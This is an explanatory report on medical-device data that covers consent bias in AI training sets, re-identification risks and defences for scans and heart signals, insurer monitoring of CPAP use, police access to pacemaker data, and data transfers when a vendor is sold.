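The campaign group medConfidential thinks researchers exaggerate the damage, and argues in *GPDOO numbers* (2026) that, on the best evidence, opt-outs have "no material effect". This is nearly right if people opt out at random. Tazare and colleagues imagined a study of a rare cancer in 10 million adults with an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in cases. That chance would drop to 78% if 5% of people opted out at random, and to 71% if 20% did.

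Refusals that depend on health are more serious, because they can create false patterns in the remaining data. Tazare and colleagues simulated a population in which anxiety and a rare cancer were unrelated, and showed that a false link could appear if both conditions affected the decision to opt out. For example, suppose 5% of people with neither condition opted out, 10% of people with only one and 30% of people with both. In the remaining records, people with anxiety would seem to have about 18% lower odds of the cancer. A model trained on those records could wrongly predict a lower cancer risk for people with anxiety.

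### A worked example with 10,000 heart patients

The size of the distortion depends on how many people are missing as well as who they are. Suppose a vendor wants recordings from 10,000 patients with heart monitors, of whom 1,000 (10%) also have heart failure. Suppose these patients are twice as likely as the others to refuse or, when the vendor asks by letter, half as likely to agree. The rates in the table are invented, but the totals are close to the real ones from England, the pooled opt-in studies and the Australian trial.

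| How the vendor asks | Agree or stay in, without heart failure | Agree or stay in, with heart failure | Patients in the data | Share with heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 95% | 90% | 9,450 | 9.5% |
| Opt-in, mostly in person | 85% | 70% | 8,350 | 8.4% |
| Opt-in by letter, no reminder | 22% | 11% | 2,090 | 5.3% |

The share of patients with heart failure in the data stays close to the true 10% with the opt-out but falls by almost half with the letter, leaving only 110 of these patients.

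The vendor can try to correct this by reweighting, or counting some patients more than others during training and testing. In the letter example, each patient with heart failure would count about 9.1 times (1,000 divided by 110) and every other patient about 4.5 times (9,000 divided by 1,980). Patients with heart failure would again make up 10% of the weighted data. The vendor needs to know how many of the original 10,000 patients had the condition to calculate these weights. Clinics could supply that total without releasing the records of anyone who refused.

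Reweighting works only if the 110 patients resemble the 890 who are missing. If the most seriously ill rarely answered the letter, reweighting would make the milder cases count for more. The data would then match the full group on the characteristics used for weighting but still underrepresent the seriously ill. The New Zealand register might have this problem. If patients whose cancer had spread were less likely to be included than other patients of the same age, weighting by age would not correct the gap. Tazare and colleagues make a similar point about England, where researchers cannot correct for the opt-outs because they no longer have access to the data they would need.

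Small numbers are a problem even when the patients who agreed are typical. If only three of the 110 had a rare rhythm, giving their recordings a large weight would make the model depend on those three recordings. The vendor would do better to recruit more patients with that rhythm, for instance by sending reminders or having clinics ask in person.

The mix of patients in the data also affects a device's published accuracy. If a model found 97% of true episodes in most patients but only 85% in those with heart failure, its accuracy would be 95.8% across all 10,000 patients and 96.4% in the letter data, a difference too small for a buyer to notice. Separate figures for patients with heart failure would show the weakness, if enough of them had agreed to the use of their data for the figures to be reliable.

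### A trial that could settle it

None of these studies trained an AI model with and without the patients who refused. De Man and colleagues compared the people who agreed with those who did not, and Tazare and colleagues simulated how refusals would affect a medical statistic. The New York researchers did not separate the effect of giving patients more information from the effect of the default, which is the main obstacle to comparing their results with Kaiser's.

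A trial could randomly assign patients registering for a heart monitor's app to one of four screens. Each screen would give a brief or a full explanation and let patients either opt in to or opt out of having their data used for product development. Their choices would take effect, and refusing would not affect their care. About 690 patients per screen would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 90% to 85%. A week later, the researchers would ask patients who receives their recordings, whether they could have refused, and whether they would now choose differently. Clinics would supply totals for age, income and illness to show which patients were missing.

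Measuring the effect of refusals on a model is harder, because the researchers are not allowed to train on the recordings of people who refused. They could instead take an existing archive that they are allowed to use in full and delete recordings to match the pattern of refusals in the trial. They would then train the same model on the full archive, on the reduced one, and on a third version with the same number of recordings deleted at random. If the model did worse after the patterned deletion than after the random one, that would show harm from losing particular patients rather than from having less data. The researchers would test all three models on the same recordings and report separate results for sicker and poorer patients.

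This method would miss any reason for refusing that the clinics' totals do not reflect. To check for such reasons, an independent body could go back to the patients who refused and ask to use their recordings once, only to test the finished models. Some would probably agree, since people who object to helping build a company's product may not mind helping to test it.

If the full explanation improved patients' understanding and the model lost little accuracy for any group, the case against asking patients to agree would be very weak. If patients understood no more than before and the model became worse for those with heart failure, the Irish healthcare professional's warning would look right. It is also quite possible that understanding would improve and the model would become somewhat worse, so both sides should agree before the trial starts how much accuracy they would give up, and for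 which patients.

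## Whether de-identified scans and signals can be traced back to a person

AdvaMed's case for reusing de-identified data without consent holds only if nobody can identify the patients. In a table of names and dates, a hospital can see which columns to delete. Scans and signals are harder to de-identify because the shape of a patient's ribs, brain or heartbeat can identify them. Deleting the patient's name leaves that shape in the data, and diagnostic models often depend on the shape.

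### A unique record, a match and a name

Researchers and journalists use "re-identification" to mean three different things. A record is unique if nobody else's record has the same details. Two records match if someone can tell that they come from the same person, without necessarily knowing who that is. A record is named if someone attaches it to a real identity.

An attacker who matches two de-identified records needs outside data to learn the patient's name. Matching two nameless chest X-rays shows only that they came from the same patient. If one of the X-rays carries a name, the same comparison reveals whose record the other belongs to, along with any diagnosis stored with it. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) make the same point about brain scans, where the matching method is the same whether or not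 the reference data include names. The practical risk therefore depends heavily on who holds comparable data with names attached.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of EU data protection authorities, proposes three tests. An organisation can safely treat data as anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to a record elsewhere or infer something specific about the person. Data that fail a test may still be anonymous if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the patient. Whether data are anonymous can differ between organisations, so the same scans may be personal data for a hospital and anonymous for an independent research institute.

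### Faces, X-rays and step counts

An MRI scan of the brain also records the surface of the face. In 2019 Christopher Schwarz and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, reconstructed faces from the scans of 84 volunteers and photographed the same people. Commercial face-recognition software then picked the right scan for 70 of the 84 photographs (83%). An attacker would need only a photograph with a name, which is easy to find for most people.

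The task was easier than many real searches would be. According to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, the software started from one person's photograph and chose among a small set of scans. It is much harder to start from an unknown scan and search the whole population for the person it shows.

Later work with Microsoft's face-recognition service reached 98%, and Microsoft has since restricted access to it. Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025) tested free software on 182 people in *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants*. The best packages matched 58–59% of them, while guessing would have matched about one person. Restricting Microsoft's service clearly helped, but not enough to make the faces safe to share.

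Chest X-rays can be distinctive even though they show no face. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. They trained a neural network to determine whether two X-rays showed the same person, and it was correct for 95.6% of 100,000 test pairs from other patients. A version of the network matched 86% of same-patient pairs taken twelve years apart, apparently from the shape of the lungs and ribs.

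An attacker could name a patient this way only if they had another chest X-ray of that patient and knew whose it was. A hospital that had treated the patient before would have one, but a stranger usually would not.

Na and colleagues (2018) used data from activity trackers that participants in a US health survey had worn for a week. Their software combined activity totals for 20-minute periods with demographic details, and correctly matched 94.9% of 4,720 adults in one round of the survey. An attacker would need named activity data and the same demographic details, which an employer with a fitness programme might have. But each person's data in the study came from a single week, and the employer would probably have data from other weeks, when the person's routine might have been different.

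Rocher and colleagues (2019) used a statistical model to estimate how often a set of personal details points to only one person. They did not match any scans or signals. Their best-known estimate, which *Pseudonymisation of neuroimages and data protection* repeats, is that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any data set. The attacker would have to know all 15 for the person concerned, and de-identification normally removes or blurs several of them. With enough details, though, only one person fits, so the study weakens the common defence that a match in a small sample may be a coincidence because someone outside the sample could fit equally well.

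### Heart signals

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and its waves differ from person to person. Researchers have matched people by their ECGs since 2001. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025), a review, gives accuracies from 75% to 100%, depending on the device, the length of the test and the time between recordings.

Many of the highest figures come from recordings made in a single session. The electrodes are then in the same place and the patient is in much the same state, so the software may partly be recognising the session. Thiebaud, Chauchat and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cardiac Features*, measured the difference with exercise tests on 1,651 patients in Marseille. The equal error rate, at which the software accepts strangers as often as it rejects the right person, was 1.0% within a session but 5.6% between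 sessions typically about a year apart.

Those results used eight leads, or electrical views of the heart. With the best single lead, the error rate between sessions was 13.5%. The single-lead result is relevant to a monitor like Abbott's, which records from one spot under the skin. Matching its signal to a hospital ECG would probably be harder still, because the two devices record from different positions, but none of these experiments tested that.

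*ECG Biometrics with ArcFace-Inception* (Scagnetto, 2026) reports the largest test. Scagnetto trained a model on hospital ECGs from Trieste to find another recording from the same patient. The model's top match was correct for 95% of recordings in Trieste, 83% in a US data set of 63,895 patients and 69% in another of 118,756. Accuracy may have been higher in Trieste partly because Scagnetto removed outliers from that data and kept recordings from only one type of machine.

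Matching was also harder when the recordings were further apart in time. In two sets of about 14,500 patients each, the first choice was right for 79% and 69% of patients when the recordings were one year apart, and for 64% and 56% when they were five years apart. Having more recordings per patient made matching easier. Among 7,000 patients, the success rate rose from 66% with two recordings each to 88% with seven. Someone under long-term monitoring is therefore easier to match than someone who had a single check-up.

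An attacker could also focus on the most reliable matches. In the largest data set, the model gave at least 90% confidence to 36% of its first choices, and only 3.3% of those were wrong. The overall success rate of 69% may therefore understate the risk to patients with the most distinctive heartbeats.

All of Scagnetto's searches had a correct answer, because every patient had another recording in the data. A real attacker often wouldn't know whether the person they were looking for was there. *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (Wang, Khatibi and colleagues, 2025) included people who were absent from the data, in a test with about 109 participants. The headline accuracy was 85%, but it fell to 74% in the scenario the researchers consider realistic. Even in that scenario, the attacker had the considerable advantage of training data from the same public data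 sets as the target.

At its best setting, Wang and colleagues' software wrongly matched 15.6% of the people who were not in the data to someone who was, and missed 12.8% of those who were present. At these rates, most matches in a large search would be wrong. Suppose an attacker has named ECGs from 10,000 people, of whom 100 are in a de-identified data set. The software would find at most 87 of the 100, but it would also match about 1,540 of the other 9,900 to somebody, so only about one match in 19 would be right.

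### Large imaging models and clinical notes

Vendors increasingly use foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Such a model can turn a scan into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers that summarises the scan. A hospital might share embeddings instead of scans to try to protect patients.

Bajar and colleagues tested five such models, none of which was designed to recognise individuals, on repeated brain scans from two groups of 150 and 69 people. With the riskiest model, the closest embedding came from the same person for 92% of scans in the larger group and 99% in the smaller one. The figures for the safest model were 14% and 78%. The embeddings also revealed the person's recorded sex, with an accuracy of up to 91% in the larger group and 95% in the smaller one.

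A list of 15 anatomical measurements did almost as well as the riskiest model, matching 75% and more than 99%. The fingerprint therefore seems to come from the anatomy itself, and a large model merely preserves it. Although every scan in the test again had a correct match available, and the groups were far smaller than a hospital's archive, the result is good evidence that a hospital can't assume embeddings are anonymous.

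The evidence on other images is more disputed. Nebbia, Kumar and colleagues (2025) worked with eye images and chest X-rays in *Re-identification of patients from imaging features extracted by foundation models*. Critics replied that near-identical images explained the matches. Software can pair two pictures of an eye taken minutes apart without learning anything lasting about the patient. The Week's *Can AI identify you from medical images?* (2026) quotes a commentary that mentions rates of up to 94% for retinal imaging, while warning that predicting someone's age or sex is not the same as identifying them.

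General-purpose models for heart signals are worse at matching recordings to patients than software built for that purpose. In *From Token to Rhythm* (2025), the best of four models, with no training for the task, ranked the right patient first for about half of 608 pairs of recordings.

Clinical notes carry a different risk, because they describe events that other people may know about. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a patient who has posted a photograph from a sleep laboratory, the hospital's location and some distinctive symptoms. A note with the same hospital, month and symptoms could be traced to that patient even if it contained no name. Language models make the search easier, because they can compare thousands of notes with public posts and recognise the same event described in different words. The example suggests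 that the doctors' notes in the University of Chicago's records were a more obvious weakness than a nameless X-ray would have been, although it does not establish how often such tracing would work.

### A birth year, a region and an implant date

Ordinary details, such as those that stay in Abbott's research data, can single out a patient even if the signal does not. Suppose clinics in one region implant five heart monitors a day, or 1,825 a year, and the patients' birth years are spread evenly over 50 years. Suppose also that an attacker, perhaps a colleague who remembers the day of the operation, knows one patient's region, birth year and implant date.

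| What the data set contains | Other patients who fit, on average | Chance that nobody else fits |
|---|---|---|
| Region, birth year and year of implant | 36.5 | Almost none |
| Region, birth year and month of implant | 3 | 5% |
| Region, birth year and exact date | 0.1 | 90% |
| Region, birth year and a date shifted by up to 182 days either way | 36.5 | Almost none |

With the exact date, the record is probably unique, and the colleague can identify the patient. Shifting the date protects the patient about as well as giving only the year, because the colleague has to consider everyone whose true date could fall within the range of the shift. A shift of up to a week would protect the patient much less, because only about 1.5 other patients could match the record.

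Developers often need the time between two events, so a hospital may move all of one patient's dates by the same number of days. This keeps the intervals correct, but an attacker who knows one of them can use it to help identify the patient. If the colleague knows that a check-up followed the implant by 43 days, and such gaps are spread evenly over 100 days, only about 0.4 of the 36.5 other patients would be expected to share that interval. The chance that nobody else fits rises to 69%. I-MED's method of giving each date a random value prevents this use of intervals if the hospital draws each value separately, but developers then lose the true intervals too.

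These details also make a weak match between signals much more dangerous, because an ECG too imprecise to identify someone on its own can still be enough to choose among a few dozen patients. In the search for 10,000 people, the attacker had at most 87 correct names and about 1,540 false ones. If the attacker also knew everyone's birth year and region, and each region held 5% of the patients, only about one false match in 1,000 would agree on both details. That would leave one or two false names, or somewhat more if people of the same age have similar heart signals.

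### Why the practical risk may be small

Defenders of data sharing can fairly object that almost none of this research identified a stranger by name. All the studies in the review of ECG recognition used public databases that contained no identifying health information. Packhäuser and colleagues matched unnamed X-rays to one another. Schwarz and colleagues did match scans to known people, but those people were volunteers whom the team had photographed for the purpose.

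Named reference data are also scarce for many kinds of recording. *Retinal imaging in an era of open science and privacy protection* (2025) argues against treating retinal images as biometric data, because they usually require special equipment and no large identification database is linked to them. This is a good argument for retinal scans, but it is weaker for ECGs, which smartwatches now record under named accounts, and it does not apply to scans that show the face.

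Few documented attacks have succeeded against properly de-identified health data. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam et al., 2011) found 14 published attacks, which re-identified 26% of records on average. But only two involved data de-identified to existing standards, and the one on health data succeeded for about 0.013% of records. More recently, *Restricted access data in the neurosciences* found no evidence that anyone without matching data could pick out a person from a large population using properly anonymised scans that don't show the face.

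The review of attacks predates today's methods of matching images and signals, and researchers carried out most of the published attacks. Someone who identified a patient to blackmail them or set their insurance premium would have no reason to publish, and the patient might never find out. The lack of known cases is still evidence that such attacks are uncommon, but it isn't enough to estimate precisely how often they happen.

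Contracts and controlled access reduce the risk further. The two US heart data sets that Scagnetto used are open only to people who have registered with verified credentials and accepted a data use agreement. But a contract mainly deters people with something to lose, and it doesn't bind someone who steals the file. A secure environment like the one the EHDS requires offers more protection, because users can't download the recordings and compare them with named ones elsewhere. The operator can also stop users from bringing in named ECGs or photographs.

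Ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a patient's name printed on an image, may well expose more patients than using a neural network to match scans like fingerprints. Packhäuser and colleagues report that in 2017 Google cancelled the release of 100,000 chest X-rays two days before publication, after the US National Institutes of Health warned that they still contained personal information.

### What the technical defences cost

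Removing the face from a brain scan, known as defacing, makes the easiest attack harder, which is matching the face to a photograph. *Restricted access data in the neurosciences* describes an experiment that still matched about 30% of people after defacing. The brain's own shape also remains, and Bajar and colleagues cite an earlier study of theirs in which software matched 66–73% of people from defaced scans. Defacing is still well worth doing for most patients, because an attacker who relies on the brain needs another brain scan of the same person.

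How much de-facing reduces a scan's usefulness depends on how the data will be used. Removing the nose matters little for a model that detects brain tumours, but researchers who combine MRI with magnetic recordings of brain activity need facial landmarks to align the two. *Modified MRI Anonymization (De-Facing) for Improved MEG Coregistration* therefore tested a version of de-facing that keeps the nose. People still found it significantly harder to match the scans with photographs, though software might do better than they did.

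Adding random noise is a poor defence for scans and signals, because noise strong enough to hide the patient also hides the disease. *LAPIS* (Paul, Shovo and Sidibé, 2026) compared noise with methods that learn which parts of a chest X-ray to change. The attackers in the study had trained on the altered images, as a determined attacker would. In the table, 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect performance, so a good defence lowers the first score and keeps the second high.

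| Version of the X-rays | Matching two X-rays of one patient | Diagnosis by a model trained on this version |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.974 | 0.812 |
| Random noise | 0.897 | 0.741 |
| PriCheXy-Net, which bends the image | 0.826 | 0.768 |
| LAPIS, which replaces identifying features | 0.791 | 0.786 |

Noise reduced accuracy the most and gave the least protection. LAPIS did better on both counts, but its matching score of 0.791 is still well above what guessing would achieve, so the altered X-rays are harder to match but not anonymous. Accuracy also fell unevenly, with a larger drop for emphysema, a lung disease that appears as a faint change in texture. Patients with several X-rays, who are most exposed to this kind of matching, were also sicker. Half of their images showed a disease or other abnormality, compared with 27% for patients who had only one.

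Alterations made by a trained network may work better for heart signals. Ki, Park and colleagues (2026), in *REAN*, trained a network to make small alterations to ECGs from 186 people. Software identified the right person from 96% of the original recordings and from none of the altered ones. The score for diagnosing irregular rhythms stayed above 0.99 after these alterations, whereas random noise reduced it to 0.62. Ki and colleagues say this is because identity and rhythm depend on largely different features of the signal.

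The result is promising, but the diagnostic test covered only four types of rhythm. A hospital that altered its whole archive could lose a feature that someone later needs to detect another disease. It would be safer to keep the originals under tight control and make a separate altered copy for each project. The test also included only 186 people, so it can't establish how well the method would protect 100,000.

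Another option is federated learning, in which each hospital keeps its patients' recordings, trains the model on them, and sends back only the changes to the model. Attackers have no shared data set to search, which removes most of the risks described so far. However, the vendor can't look through the recordings to find labelling mistakes, and differences between the hospitals' equipment can make the model less accurate. The finished model may still retain traces of individual patients, as Hellmich (2026) reports from attacks on models trained with seven medical data sets.

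Differential privacy can reduce those traces by limiting how much any one patient can influence the model and adding a calculated amount of noise during training. It tends to reduce accuracy most for rare conditions, because the model has only a few patients to learn them from. A vendor that used it would need to publish separate results for patients with those conditions.

### Paying someone to try

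A regulator could hire an independent team to try to name the patients in a realistic release of de-identified data. This would show how often an outsider could succeed, which more matching experiments on public data won't do. If 3,000 people with heart monitors agreed to take part, the vendor would de-identify their recordings exactly as it does for research, and a trusted third party would keep the list of names.

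The team would get a longer list of names, including many people who were not in the data, so it could not assume that every search would find a match. It would make three attempts. In the first, it could use only what a stranger can find or buy, such as social media posts and commercial data. In the second, it would also have ECGs labelled with the volunteers' names, from their smartwatches or earlier hospital visits. In the last, it would have what a colleague or relative might know, such as the implant date. The third party would count the correct and false names and record how much each attempt cost.

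If the team identified nobody correctly, the true success rate for similar patients and attackers would probably be below 0.1%, using the standard rule of dividing three by the number of people tested. If the team could identify people only with the smartwatch recordings, the vendor would know to keep the data away from companies that hold such recordings. The test would need repeating every few years as matching software improves. If later tests identified more people, a hospital could close a secure environment, but it couldn't recall a data set that thousands of people had already downloaded.

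## What insurers, employers and police can do with device data

De-identification protects patients from strangers, but health insurers usually receive data with patients' names attached, and employers and the police often do too. The case for strict limits on device data depends partly on what these organisations do with it. The best-documented harm involves breathing machines for sleep apnoea, because insurers can see how much patients use them.

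### Two patients and their breathing machines

People with sleep apnoea repeatedly stop breathing in their sleep. Many use a continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP) machine, which blows air through a mask to keep the airway open. In November 2018, *You Snooze, You Lose*, an investigation by the US news organisation ProPublica, described two patients who had not known that their insurers were monitoring them.

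Tony Schmidt, who works in IT in Texas, registered a new machine with its manufacturer, ResMed, and opted out of further messages. The next morning ResMed emailed to congratulate him on his first night of therapy. His supplier then sent him a report on his use, and he learned that his insurer, Blue Cross Blue Shield, was receiving the data too. He complained to the federal government without success, then returned the machine and went back to a model with a removable data card, which his doctor can check.

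Eric Umansky, an editor at ProPublica, had a prescription for a new CPAP mask. When it did not arrive, he called the supplier and learned that UnitedHealthcare might not pay for it because he had used his machine for only three hours on Monday and three and a half on Tuesday. He had used it so little because he needed the new mask. The data came from a modem the supplier had sent him, and the supplier's owner conceded that the company should have told him about the monitoring.

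Schmidt's complaint was about privacy, since the data did not cost him any treatment. For Umansky, the data put prescribed equipment at risk.

### What the machines send, and to whom

Newer positive airway pressure machines transmit when and how long the patient uses them, whether the patient's breathing is still interrupted and whether the mask leaks, according to Sleep Education's *Positive Airway Pressure and Your Privacy*, a guide from the US academy of sleep physicians. The supplier or doctor, the insurer and probably the manufacturer receive the data. Resmed's *Privacy Notice* states that its travel machine also counts episodes of Cheyne-Stokes respiration. This breathing pattern is common in heart failure, so data from a machine that treats sleep apnea can also reveal signs of heart failure. Users of the travel machine can keep its data on their own phone. But Resmed tells customers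 in India that its wireless machines send data to the company's cloud even if the patient is not registered on the system that clinics use.

Cigna, a large US insurer, says the supplier enters the patient's name, date of birth and insurance number in the manufacturer's online system, which lets Cigna's contractor EviCore follow the patient's use for the first 90 days. If the patient is struggling, EviCore contacts the supplier or the doctor, but not the patient. In some other plans, suppliers had to provide a machine with a modem for those 90 days, according to EviCore's *AdventHealth Advantage Plans Sleep Management Provider Orientation* (2023). A new patient in those plans could not have relied on a data card alone, as Schmidt did.

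Some of these machines now work with AI software, such as Resmed's Smart Comfort, which the FDA has cleared. It uses a model trained on more than 100 million sleep recordings. Fierce Biotech's *FDA clears Resmed AI for personalizing CPAP settings* reports that Resmed planned a limited launch in early 2026, for new users of its app with an AirSense 11 machine. The software recommends comfort settings and does not change the prescribed air pressure, according to Sleep Review. Insurers base payment on hours of use, which a machine can record just as well without AI.

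### Four hours a night on 21 nights out of 30

Medicare, the US government's insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, first covers a CPAP machine for a three-month trial. To keep the cover, a patient must use the machine for at least four hours a night on 70% of nights in 30 consecutive days. CGS's *Positive Airway Pressure Devices* (2024), a letter to doctors from Medicare's contractors, puts this at 21 nights.

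| Use over 30 nights | Total hours | Nights that count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours on 21 nights, none on the other 9 | 84 | 21 | Meets the rule |
| 8 hours on 20 nights, none on the other 10 | 160 | 20 | Fails |
| 3 hours 45 minutes every night | 112.5 | 0 | Fails |

The 30 days can fall anywhere in the 90-day trial, so a patient has 61 possible periods and needs to succeed in only one. But a doctor must also see the patient between day 31 and day 90, review the usage data and record that the symptoms have improved. A patient who succeeds only on days 61 to 90 has almost no time left for that visit.

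According to Noridian's *Positive Airway Pressure (PAP) Devices*, guidance from another Medicare contractor, patients who fall just short of the required use still fail the trial and may have to pay. They can begin a new trial after another sleep test in a clinic and another medical evaluation. Once patients pass the trial, their own statement can be enough to show that they still use the machine.

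The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Continuous Positive Airway Pressure Devices & Accessories*, updated in May 2026, still makes Medicare cover after 12 weeks depend on adherence. Private insurers use similar rules. Excellus BlueCross BlueShield's *Continuous Positive Airway Pressure (CPAP) and Auto-Adjusting Positive Airway Pressure (APAP) Devices* (effective 15 October 2026) gives the same threshold as an example of compliance.

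Since ProPublica's investigation, Medicare has also extended this kind of monitoring to home ventilators and similar devices for people with COPD, a chronic lung disease. These patients must reach the same threshold in one 30-day period in the six months before their first evaluation, and in every month for which Medicare pays rent on the device. CHEST (2026), a society of chest physicians, accepts the first requirement but says the monthly one does not reflect clinical practice. In April 2026, the first patients had to show that they met the continuing criteria. In its *Stakeholder Letter on NIPPV NCD Access Concerns* (2026), AARC says many patients narrowly miss the threshold and asks Medicare to clarify the rule.

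### Who would lose their machine

A study at Kaiser Permanente in Southern California gives the best indication of the effects of Medicare's CPAP rule. Kaiser does not withdraw machines for low early use, so Dennis Hwang and colleagues could follow patients who would have failed to meet the rule. They studied 132,492 people who received machines between 2015 and 2023, according to The Hospitalist's *CMS CPAP Rule Could Deny Coverage for Some Who Benefit Long Term* (2026). Only 49% of all patients, and 54% of those aged 65 and over, would have met the rule.

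Of the 67,867 people who would have failed, about 24,400 (36%) were still using CPAP a year later, and about 9,500 (14%) used it for an average of at least four hours a night. Those who would have failed were more likely than those who passed to be women, non-White or poorer, so the rule would disproportionately affect these groups.

The study also partly supports the insurers, because nearly two thirds of the patients who would have failed Medicare's threshold had stopped using the machine. None of them risked losing it, so some might have tried harder under Medicare's rule. The threshold seems to identify many people who will give up, but enforcing it would also take machines away from thousands who would keep using them.

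### Why insurers want the data

Insurers argue that they should not pay for machines that patients don't use. ProPublica cites studies in which about a third of patients did not use CPAP as directed. Kristine Grow of America's Health Insurance Plans, a trade association, told ProPublica that a cheaper therapy might suit such patients better, and that monitoring helps insurers advise doctors.

Insurers can also use the data to help patients. Evernorth (2023), the Cigna business that includes EviCore, says its respiratory therapists contact providers about patients who are struggling to meet their usage goals. A call in the second week about a leaking mask could keep a patient on treatment and save the cost of the machine. But the call would have to lead to a better mask, and suppliers can be slow to act. Umansky's supplier had still not updated his machine's prescribed airflow setting two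 months after his doctor ordered the change.

Medicare's figures on waste support this argument less than they appear to, because they do not show how many CPAP machines went unused. CMS estimates that 12.5% of its CPAP payments in the 2024 reporting period, or $146.1 million, were improper. Insufficient paperwork, such as a missing sleep test, accounted for 71.2% of that amount, or about $104 million.

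### What a health insurer may ask for

HIPAA lets a supplier send usage data to a health insurer for payment purposes without the patient's authorisation. These purposes include coverage decisions and reviews of whether care is medically necessary, according to HHS's *Uses and Disclosures for Treatment, Payment, and Health Care Operations*.

The main limit is that the supplier must take reasonable steps to send only the minimum data necessary for the purpose. To apply the Medicare threshold, an insurer needs to know whether the patient reached 21 nights, but not when the patient went to bed. Total hours are not enough, because 150 hours in 30 days could mean five hours every night or ten hours on 15 nights. Excellus also requires evidence that the patient's breathing has improved, so it could probably justify asking for the number of breathing interruptions.

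In practice the limit may be weak. According to HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, a supplier may rely on a health insurer's own judgement of what it needs if doing so is reasonable. The limit also does not apply to anything the patient has authorised. Sleep Education tells patients that they must authorise the collection and use of their data when they get a machine. If what they sign is a valid HIPAA authorisation, the limit does not apply to anything it covers.

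Insurers could collect less data. Medicare already requires the treating doctor to review the usage data, so the doctor could confirm that the patient met the threshold. When ProPublica asked Grow why insurers do not rely on doctors for this, she said she did not know.

### Life and disability insurance

In ProPublica's investigation, Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a research group, asked whether poor sleep could one day affect what patients pay for health care. UnitedHealthcare replied that it uses CPAP data only to verify that patients are using their machines. US health insurers generally may not charge an individual more for having a disease, but life and disability insurers often may, so this kind of harm is more likely to come from them.

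HHS says that disability insurers are not health plans under HIPAA, and AAPC's *Is Life Insurance Data Considered PHI?* says the same of most life insurers, so the law does not cover them. A clinic therefore normally needs the patient's authorisation before it sends them records. But an insurer can refuse to consider an application without that authorisation, and once it has the records, HIPAA no longer protects them.

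Life insurers take CPAP use into account. Legal & General America's *Sleep apnea doesn't stand in the way of Standard Plus* describes an invented 55-year-old customer who gets a better rate than expected after more than a year of regular use. MassMutual's guidance on sleep apnoea also lists CPAP treatment as a factor. *Life Insurance With Sleep Apnea*, a broker's guide from Ogletree Financial, says that some insurers ask the equipment supplier for usage data and that many decline people who leave the condition untreated. These marketing materials don't show how often device data change a premium, but they suggest that the same data can help some applicants and harm others.

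### Employers

Burks and colleagues (2016), in *Nonadherence with Employer-Mandated Sleep Apnea Treatment and Increased Risk of Serious Truck Crashes*, studied a large US trucking company that required drivers with sleep apnoea to use a breathing machine and monitored whether they did. Drivers who never used it had serious preventable crashes at about five times the rate of similar drivers who were unlikely to have the condition. Drivers who ignore medical advice may also be less careful in other ways, so untreated sleep apnoea may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the employer has a stronger reason than an insurer to look at the data, because a driver who falls asleep can kill other people.

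US disability law generally lets employers require medical information from staff only if it is relevant to the job and necessary for the business. Voluntary health programmes can collect more, but workers offered a discount for joining may not feel entirely free to refuse.

Employers can also gain access to device data through the health plans they sponsor. An employer may see patients' data only to administer the plan, according to Accountable's *Are Health Plans Covered by HIPAA?*, and HIPAA does not allow it to use the data for decisions about jobs. Keeping these uses separate is hardest in a small company, where the person who handles the health plan may also handle dismissals. After an injury at work, a clinic can send records to a workers' compensation insurer without the patient's authorisation, but only to the extent that state law requires the disclosure, according to HHS.

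### The Ohio pacemaker case

In 2016 a fire caused nearly $400,000 of damage to Ross Compton's house in Middletown, Ohio. Compton told police that he had woken up, packed some belongings, broken the bedroom window with a cane, thrown the bags out and carried them to his car. Police obtained a warrant for his pacemaker data, which included his heart rate and rhythms before, during and after the fire. A cardiologist who reviewed the data thought it "highly improbable" that a man with Compton's medical conditions could have done all this in the time he described. Prosecutors charged him with aggravated arson and insurance fraud.

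A lawyer for a man charged with arson argued that doctor-patient privilege covered his pacemaker data because technicians had collected them at a hospital for a doctor's use. The lawyer contrasted them with phone data, which anyone could download from the cloud. Prosecutors replied that police also need a warrant to search a phone, and that police had obtained one for the pacemaker data. *Man's pacemaker data can be introduced at arson trial* (Associated Press, 2017) reported that the judge allowed the evidence. The judge later repeated that decision.

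Compton appealed before the trial but died in 2020 while the appeal was pending, according to Journal-News' *Prosecutor*. No jury weighed the evidence, and the trial judge's rulings do not bind other courts. The case is good evidence that police can obtain heart data with a warrant, but it does not settle whether they should be able to use that data.

The lawyer's comparison with phones would be weaker for a newer implant such as Abbott's heart monitor, which sends its recordings to a cloud service. Police could therefore take a warrant to the company without involving the patient or a hospital technician. The recordings could also clear a suspect, for instance by supporting their claim that they fainted.

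### When a vendor is sold

If a device company is sold, patients can stop buying from it, but they cannot easily replace an implant. Resmed's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows the company to transfer personal information to a buyer, including in a bankruptcy. Resmed may also show some of it to lenders and advisers before a deal is complete. When HIPAA covers patients' data, Resmed generally acts as the clinic's contractor, so its contract with the clinic should limit what a buyer can do with that data. A buyer can more easily use data that Resmed has already de-identified.

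If a company has promised customers not to transfer their data, US bankruptcy law requires a court to approve any sale that would break the promise, after an independent privacy ombudsman has had the chance to advise. Patients may unknowingly lose this protection if the company's policy allows transfers from the start.

The genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025. The court appointed an ombudsman and approved a sale to a non-profit organisation led by the company's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, which promised to follow the existing privacy policy. Customers could ask the company to delete their data before the sale. If a heart-monitor company were sold, its patients would have less freedom to leave, because the new owner might also run the service that sends alerts to their clinics.

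### Banning harmful uses or restricting access

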